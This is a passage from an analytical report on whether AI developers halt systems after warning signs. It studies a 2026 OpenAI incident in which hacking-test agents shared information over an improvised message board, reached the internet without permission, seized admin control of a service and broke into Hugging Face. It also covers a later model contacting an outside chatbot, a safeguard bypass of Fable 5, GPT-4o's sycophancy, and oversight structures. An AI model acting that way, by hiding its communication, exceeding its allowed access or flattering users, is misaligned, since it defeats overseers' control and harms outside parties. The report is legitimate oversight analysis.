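According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board, through which agents that were supposed to work separately had begun to share information. The team also noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told, and it is unclear whether the team could have stopped the work itself. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, take this to mean that OpenAI knew of the problem in May, though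 it is safer to say that one team knew.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using a shared software service both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. This is the clearest decision in the record to keep a test running, because the staff had correctly identified the source of the alarm and had evidently considered stopping. They seem to have missed that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before.

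The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. They revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI did stop the tests for about two days, and the decision to restart them probably mattered most. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. It says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time, or see why it mattered that agents were communicating. Yet responders, apparently in the same part of the company, had linked the board to the tests eight days earlier.

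The repairs closed the route the agents had used but did not change the model's tendency to look for routes like it. OpenAI had trained the prototype while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI kept the tests running because nobody there noticed the first warnings. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

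### The missing monitoring and the employees' emails

In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead, which is a much bigger admission. In the post, OpenAI also blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many of its main training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

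On 29 September The New York Times reported, in an article that DT Next republished, that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that no extra security measures followed, and that workers had raised similar concerns for months, but each time the company dismissed them or acted too slowly.

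Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting problems. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. He did not address the emails in his reply, as reported.

The employees are anonymous, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the paper's reporters saw the messages, and OpenAI's account confirms a gap in the monitoring. Executives had a general warning that nobody was watching closely enough, but the emails do not show that they knew agents were getting out, and the specific warnings of May and June may never have reached them. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, calls the company greedy and compares the affair to the Ford Pinto. The comparison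 goes too far on present evidence, because nothing published shows anyone at OpenAI weighing the harm to outsiders against a release date.

### The pause and the return to work

OpenAI's response to the incident took far more time and computing power than stopping one test in June would have. The company immediately halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

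The pause also covered some training for GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The policy had committed the company to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the delay came from lessons from the incident.

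The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the company's safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI had run a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. Without the usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra in early September. It had not announced a date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

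OpenAI also rewrote its incident procedure and promised to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. This suggests that these things had been unclear in June and July. Under a rule already in place, staff paged for the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, because staff are now expected to stop the activity if they are in doubt.

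The new arrangements were soon tested, on 20 September, when a research model in a restricted training run found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the alert was in the most severe class, staff exceeded their 30-minute limit by about two hours.

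OpenAI found that its monitors had rated some cases less severely than it expected. When an agent had not found the information it wanted, reviewers had sometimes assumed that it had failed to get out, even though its requests had reached outside services. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company revised its procedures again. Detection time had fallen since July from about a week to a quarter of an hour, but the human part of the system was still slow.

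OpenAI reacted more strongly this time. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company paused training, testing and most tool use for all of its most capable models, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also abandoned further training of the model involved. The pause lasted until the end of September.

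In October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the open internet (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο*, 2026). A month earlier, an OpenAI security engineer had answered demands to disconnect the models by explaining how many outside resources training needs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the safety gained would justify the burden on a company acting alone. OpenAI avoided some of the difficulty by building a large store of saved web pages for its models to search. Training without internet access may have seemed less practical than it was because nobody had yet had to make it work.

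### Which explanation fits the documents?

Critics say OpenAI put its schedule first. The reported emails support this as an explanation for why the tests lacked monitoring, which would have taken computing power and engineers' time. They are weaker evidence that the schedule explains the advice of 27 June. No published document mentions a deadline that day, and stopping a prototype run would not by itself have delayed a product. Schedule pressure may also have had an indirect effect. Staff who had seen executives answer safety concerns with release dates might not have bothered to ask for a halt, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

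In its own account, OpenAI puts more weight on information that did not reach the right people. This looks like the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. The leaders handling the July outage might have been more cautious if they had known about the message board.

But OpenAI could see a serious problem without that information, because its own responders had just found that something in the tests had taken administrator control of an internal service. It could have kept the hacking tests off until it had tried hard to break out of the repaired environment itself. It did much more of this testing after the break-in.

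The easiest explanation for the decisions of 27 June and 7 July is that staff treated a new kind of event as a familiar one. Signs of hacking are expected in a hacking test, so the alarm may have seemed harmless once it was traced to the test. A week later, staff handled the break-in as an ordinary software flaw, which they patched and reported before continuing the tests. NASA's engineers had treated damaged O-rings in much the same way. OpenAI now says that such agent behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

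OpenAI's response to another model supports this explanation. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes a model built for long tasks that kept looking for ways around its restrictions during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access to it. So people at the company could recognise this behaviour as a reason to stop, at least when it appeared outside a hacking test.

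The problem may not have been new. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI quoting an employee who told Time magazine that from the outside the incident felt like a big warning shot, but internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, some staff may have reacted calmly because they had seen similar incidents before without serious consequences. This would be normalization of deviance, which better reporting lines alone would not fix, because people rarely report what they consider normal.

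By the standard in this report's first section, OpenAI could clearly have stopped the tests. The warnings' credibility under the company's own rules is less clear, because it had apparently never specified which agent behaviour required escalation. There is also no good evidence that the people who let the tests continue did so to protect the company's products. The executives came closest to showing a wrong priority when they reportedly told the two employees that the release schedule was the reason for not waiting. Nearly everything known about the decisions before the restart comes from OpenAI, which asked its outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

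Other developers have had similar incidents, which suggests that OpenAI's schedule cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing contractor misconfigured the environment. Google has also reported an escape. The New York Times reported that in all these cases the companies did not know at the time what their models were doing.

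OpenAI has the most known incidents, about a dozen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, blames very bad security and careless training, though he adds that its competitors are not much better. The count also depends on how hard each company has looked. OpenAI has searched the records of millions of past runs, and it learned from that review only in August that an agent had broken into an Australian government health portal in June.

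In August, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a halt like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was a confident claim, given that Anthropic had found its own three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. By October, Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access to the open internet, about two weeks before OpenAI announced the same step.

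## Have AI companies withdrawn systems that raised alarms?

OpenAI's hacking tests served no customers, so stopping them would have disappointed few people outside the company. Three developers have publicly faced the harder choice of whether to withdraw a product that people already used. Cruise, a robotaxi company, kept its cars on the road after one dragged a pedestrian, until a regulator intervened. OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users within days of releasing it, but needed two attempts to retire the model from ChatGPT. Anthropic kept its Fable 5 model online despite a security concern, until US government restrictions led the company to shut it down.

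### Cruise's robotaxis

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response, drawing on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. By 3:45 the morning after the accident, an engineer had worked out from the taxi's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and had told colleagues in a group chat. At a meeting of senior leaders shortly after noon, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a software fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer,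 decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the taxis' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

Cruise's safety record was weak evidence about what a taxi would do after hitting someone, which was what worried the staff. The company's cars had driven more than five million miles before one was involved in injuring a pedestrian, which suggested that they rarely hit people. The record showed only one such collision, and the taxi had driven on afterward. Vogt and West wanted proof that they should stop, as NASA's managers had before the Challenger launch.

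Grounding the fleet would have hurt Cruise while it was trying to expand in San Francisco. Its majority owner, General Motors (GM), had planned for it to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. The public would have lost little, because the city had other taxis. Cruise could also have put human safety drivers back behind the wheel, which the regulator's eventual suspension still allowed. Vogt may sincerely have disagreed. He later told the head of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that he had wanted to make driving safer since he was 13.

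On 3 October Cruise's staff briefed several public bodies. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself". They did not bring up the dragging themselves, although a company lawyer had called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes from a preparatory meeting. A poor internet connection disrupted the video during the briefings for the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA received a copy within hours, but the DMV did not get one for ten days. City officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and immediately asked why the car had moved again.

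Cruise treated journalists worse, showing them a shorter video that ended at the impact and telling them that the taxi had "immediately" come to a complete stop. Its communications team kept giving out this statement for hours after its senior members knew it was false.

The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, 22 days after the accident, it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in California. It said that the cars might not respond safely to an accident involving a pedestrian and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Within three days Cruise paused its driverless cars in every city. It then recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles for a software update that would have kept the taxi from moving again.

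Whether Cruise meant to mislead its regulators is disputed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thought the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to deceive them. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Leaders had focused on correcting news reports that wrongly blamed the taxi for the original collision. However, the firm was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators, and did not examine whether the cars were safe.

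Cruise made a stronger admission to federal prosecutors, accepting responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise had left the dragging out of the written crash reports it filed on 3 and 11 October, and first included it on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. The law firm explained that a paralegal had prepared the reports with little supervision. The admission carries more weight than that explanation because a company has good reason to resist a criminal charge, although some companies accept such terms to avoid a trial. The admission also does not establish who at Cruise had the intent.

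Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA, tiny sums compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had put into the company by the end of 2024 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*). Losing the permit did far more damage. Cruise removed much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis, citing the cost and growing competition. A voluntary pause on 3 October would probably have been much cheaper, especially if Cruise had told the regulators everything that day.

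### GPT-4o's rollback and return

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model's answers sycophantic, meaning too flattering or agreeable. They could also validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One likely cause was that OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

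Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. Results from the standard tests looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI released it on the basis of the trial and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check for this fault because people tend to like a model that flatters them, so the testers' vague unease was more valuable than it must have seemed at the time. Boisjoly had a similar problem at Thiokol, where managers wanted numbers and he had mostly judgement. OpenAI has since promised to block a release because of such judgements, even when the figures look good.

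OpenAI rolled the update back quickly. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company lost little by withdrawing the update because the earlier version still worked and nobody had had time to grow attached to the new one.

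OpenAI found it much harder to remove GPT-4o altogether. When it launched the model's successor, GPT-5, in August 2025, it dropped GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts with no notice period (Willison, 2025). This was a product change, and there is no sign that a safety warning prompted it. Users were furious. One wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, in a post that received 10,000 votes of support, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that others cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August every paying user had it.

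Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that the company had cut short its safety testing to release the model ahead of a rival. Other families filed similar suits in November. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Adam died two weeks before the April update, so the suit concerns the model in general, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn.

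Bringing GPT-4o back was not clearly wrong. Losing a chatbot overnight could hurt someone who relies on it during a depression, and OpenAI had already removed the most flattering version. But the protests showed how attached users were to the model, which is not evidence that it was safe. The most attached users may also have been among those most at risk from it. OpenAI could have restored it for a fixed period to give users time to adjust. Instead, Altman said the company would monitor usage before deciding how long to keep it.

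The model stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Even 0.1% of 500 million people would be 500,000, and many of them protested again. Fortune (2026) reported that a podcast host told Altman during an appearance that month that thousands of messages about the model were coming in. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, but kept the model available to developers who build products on it.

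OpenAI retired the model when few people still used it and gave low usage as the reason, so the retirement is poor evidence that the company will withdraw a popular model because it endangers users. The lawsuits would have been a better test if they had come in August 2025, when the protests were at their height.

### Fable 5 and the disputed telephone calls

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to help them defend software against hackers. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software weaknesses. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness.

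Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the Trump administration on 11 June, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which retold a Politico report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. A person familiar with the discussions said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

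The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. White House officials said they tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. One said they had been "begging" the company to work with them, and that export controls were a last resort. Officials said they at first could not reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false".

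A person familiar with Anthropic's position said nobody had begged or even asked the company to cooperate. According to this person, the White House gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. A person close to the company said officials first contacted Amodei at around noon and he joined the discussions within about 75 minutes. In the meantime, Anthropic had offered other executives for officials to talk to.

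On these timings, about four hours passed between Amodei's arrival and the government's order, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. That is long enough for both a long argument and a 90-minute deadline. The accounts still conflict on whether officials gave Anthropic a real chance to examine the problem and propose a fix. No recording or transcript of the three calls is public.

The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It said that the weaknesses it had seen Fable identify were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic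 argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including small and older ones, and all of them could write the same demonstration code, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is a strong reply to the specific example but a weaker one to the worry behind it, because one demonstration shows only the minimum a bypass can do. On 12 June nobody could be sure that a similar trick would not release Fable's more dangerous abilities. A White House official said that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability, but the agency's assessment is not public.

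Officials also distrusted the company by then. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a republished Washington Post article, describes an earlier dispute over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China. They said Anthropic took days to name the extra organisations. A person close to Anthropic replied that the company had not withheld a partner's name, and it quickly ended the South Korean company's access.

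Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook and the first to sign a public letter against the order, said, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty". He had a point about proportion, because the published demonstration added little to what other models could do. But his comparison overstates the order's severity, since the suspension ends once the company fixes the fault.

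The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says the centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the original danger was probably modest, but we have only the company's account of the government's view. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its future models and their safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

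Anthropic kept Fable online until the order arrived, but this does not look like a clear case of putting a key system ahead of the public. The company had said at the launch that people would find narrow ways around the safeguards, so under its own rules, the discovery of one was no reason to take Fable offline. Anthropic wrote those rules itself, but its claim that no developer could meet a stricter standard was reasonable. If officials really gave no details, it also had little evidence to weigh against its own tests.

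Even so, Anthropic might have done better to suspend Fable voluntarily over the weekend. The model had been on sale for three days, and customers could return to an older Claude model. One entrepreneur building software with Fable told The Washington Post that losing it would slow him down but not stop his business. A few days offline would have given Anthropic time to study Amazon's report and might have prevented an 18-day shutdown. The main argument against suspending it is that complying with an unexplained demand would have encouraged more of them.

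### Why OpenAI's rollback was so much quicker

Stopping was technically easy in all three cases. Anthropic turned Fable off on the day of the order, OpenAI replaced its update in about a day, and Cruise could have taken its taxis off the road just as fast. Cruise therefore chose to keep them running for the 22 days between its accident and the suspension. Only OpenAI acted before a government forced it to, and it had an earlier version ready. Cruise probably had no earlier software without the fault, and bringing back human safety drivers would have meant temporarily giving up the driverless rides that set its service apart.

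Withdrawing a model becomes harder as users grow attached to it. By August 2025, people had used GPT-4o for 15 months and some had come to depend on it emotionally. A model is easy to withdraw in its first week, but that is when the developer knows least about the harm. Evidence of slow harm, such as a chatbot's effect on someone's mental health, is likely to arrive after many users have become attached. Fable's critics in government at least acted while few people relied on it.

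These cases cannot show how often AI companies withdraw a system after a warning. Only one of the three developers, OpenAI, did so without government compulsion. Even if the three were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of developers that do this would run from about 1% to 91%. The cases are far from random, since each became public through an accident, a large number of annoyed users or a quarrel with the White House. A company may leave no public trace if it quietly drops a dangerous model before release, or if it ignores a warning and no harm follows. Adding one more case, OpenAI's decision to pause some training of GPT-6 Astra, would raise the share of voluntary stops from one in three to two in four.

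## Who inside a developer can order a stop, and will a warning reach them?

The engineers at Cruise who knew what had happened could only ask two executives to ground the taxis. Waiting for someone else to decide is especially dangerous when a system is already doing harm. On the night of 6 July 1988, a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people while two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards it.

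### What Piper Alpha's neighbours were waiting for

At about 10 p.m., workers on Piper Alpha restarted a pump, not knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Fuel escaped and exploded, wrecking the control room. Before he fled, the operator on duty pressed the emergency stop, which shut down the platform's own production.

Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil to shore through the same pipeline. A valve at Piper Alpha's end apparently failed to close tightly, so some of their oil flowed back onto the burning platform. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* describes how the oil spilled to the floor below and burned against the high-pressure gas pipes. The first gas pipe burst at about 10:20, and after that nobody could have saved the platform. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 10:40, and Claymore at about 11.

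Claymore's manager was waiting for permission from the control centre on shore, according to Steve Rae, a survivor whose talk appears in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018). The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarises the public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, is less critical of the managers. They knew that Piper Alpha had a problem but not how bad it was. They assumed that somebody would tell them to stop if necessary, but the explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications.

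Cullen found both managers "ill-prepared for an emergency on another platform" connected to their own. He thought joint training would have avoided much of the delay and indecision, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. The emergency procedures had assumed that the platforms could always communicate with each other.

It is uncertain how much a faster stop would have helped. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped, but that nobody could have emptied the gas pipes in time. To protect the first gas pipe, the oil had to stop within 20 minutes of the explosion, and the managers seem to have learned of the fire only shortly before the pipe burst. They therefore needed both the freedom to act without permission and a signal to stop before they understood what was happening. Piper Alpha lost contact with its neighbours at about 10 and was sending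 distress calls by 10:04, so a rule to stop whenever a connected platform went silent might have worked.

Stop authority is a recognised power to halt a system without first getting permission from those who profit from it. The Piper Alpha disaster suggests this power needs a named holder, because otherwise everyone can assume the decision belongs to someone else. It also needs a clear trigger, so that the holder does not spend critical minutes working out how serious the problem is. The holder must be able to act alone, since the person who would give permission may be out of reach.

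Anyone who can order a stop must also be safe from punishment after a false alarm. Nothing in these accounts shows that the two managers feared blame for stopping, but a simple calculation shows why this protection matters. Suppose that stopping a system for a day costs $1 million, and ignoring a real warning costs $50 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the warning has more than a 2% chance of being real. Someone who stops the system whenever that chance is 5% makes the right choice each time, yet on average 19 out of 20 of those stops will be unnecessary. If an employer counts them as mistakes, people will soon become reluctant to order a stop.

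### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of staff who review test results and safeguards before a release. Under the safety policy that OpenAI published in April 2025, the group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a person he designates decides, so the group cannot stop a release itself. Under the policy's first version, from 2023, the company's leaders appointed the group's members.

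Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the group's leadership rotates every year. OpenAI said this balanced continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Rotation also gives a chair little time to build the standing to oppose a launch. Obsolete also reported that OpenAI moved the head of its catastrophic-risk team to other work in July 2024, and that his successor had left the role by the following spring. The company announced neither change publicly.

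The Safety and Security Committee has much more power. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI's business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It accepted 20 conditions in return for the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreeing not to object. Under Delaware's terms, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release" (Delaware News, 2025). The committee can therefore act on a reasonable doubt, without proving that a model has crossed a risk threshold, which was not true at Thiokol or at the NRC.

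The nonprofit's board appoints and removes the company's directors, so the company cannot dismiss the committee. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not join the company's board. But most of the nonprofit's other directors served on both boards, and OpenAI promised only that within a year at least two would not serve on both, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the newspaper that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

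California's agreement with OpenAI requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, according to the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, called the result a substantial improvement on that plan but still contrary to the charity's purpose. In a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) called the mission-only rule the most important concession.

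The rule excludes the most obvious bad reason for keeping a dangerous model running. It still allows the race argument, because a director who believes the world is safer with OpenAI in the lead can vote to continue for the sake of the mission. The rule also applies only once someone treats a decision as a safety decision. In 2026, executives reportedly answered staff's complaints about unmonitored tests by pointing to the release schedule, and the question may never have reached a director.

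Neither the advisory group nor the committee is publicly known to have blocked a release. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality helps members speak frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee has ever stopped a release.

The committee's most explicit power also concerns releases, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The committee oversees development too, so it could presumably have demanded better monitoring. But a board committee cannot respond to an alarm in the middle of the night. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is closer to what Claymore and Tartan lacked, because it has a trigger and makes stopping the default. OpenAI's slow response on 20 September suggests that it still needs to practise.

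### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic has a named person with a say over each major model. Under the version of its safety policy that took effect in October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive jointly decided whether to proceed, and told the board first. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became the officer that month. A founder is harder to ignore than a junior safety manager, but Kaplan also owns part of the company whose product he may need to stop.

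The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, sits above the officer and the board. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would choose their own successors and would gradually gain the power to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The directors they have chosen include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic did not give the Trust a veto over releases. To stop a model they thought too dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace them with people who would overrule or dismiss the chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, under what Anthropic called failsafe provisions.

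Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its February 2025 safety policy said that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council would review the response plan. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, and two other executives chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. All three worked for Google. DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

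There is no public account of any of these bodies stopping a release that management wanted. Anthropic has limited access to its Mythos models to selected partners, which shows that the company can hold a model back, but not that the officer or the Trust insisted on it. The most useful evidence of what happens when such a body defies management therefore comes from OpenAI's old board.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its own staff

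On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had a clear legal right to do so and no duty to shareholders. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and would probably have collapsed if they had left. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the directors who had removed him kept a board seat.

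The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. They made their position much worse by explaining almost nothing. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details, and they had both personal loyalty and financial reasons to side with the leader.

It's doubtful that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman to stop something dangerous. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. The firm attributed it to a loss of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

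The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a committee held back one model for a month. Staff might reluctantly accept that, since it would threaten neither their jobs nor most of their wealth. The episode is better evidence against relying on the power to replace leaders, which is so drastic that directors will hesitate to use it and staff and investors have strong reasons to resist it. That is a problem for Anthropic's Trust, whose main power is to choose directors. OpenAI's present committee is better placed because it can demand less drastic action. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the crisis started the effort to restructure the company, so the committee's written powers are an indirect result of it.

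### Checking that the safeguards exist

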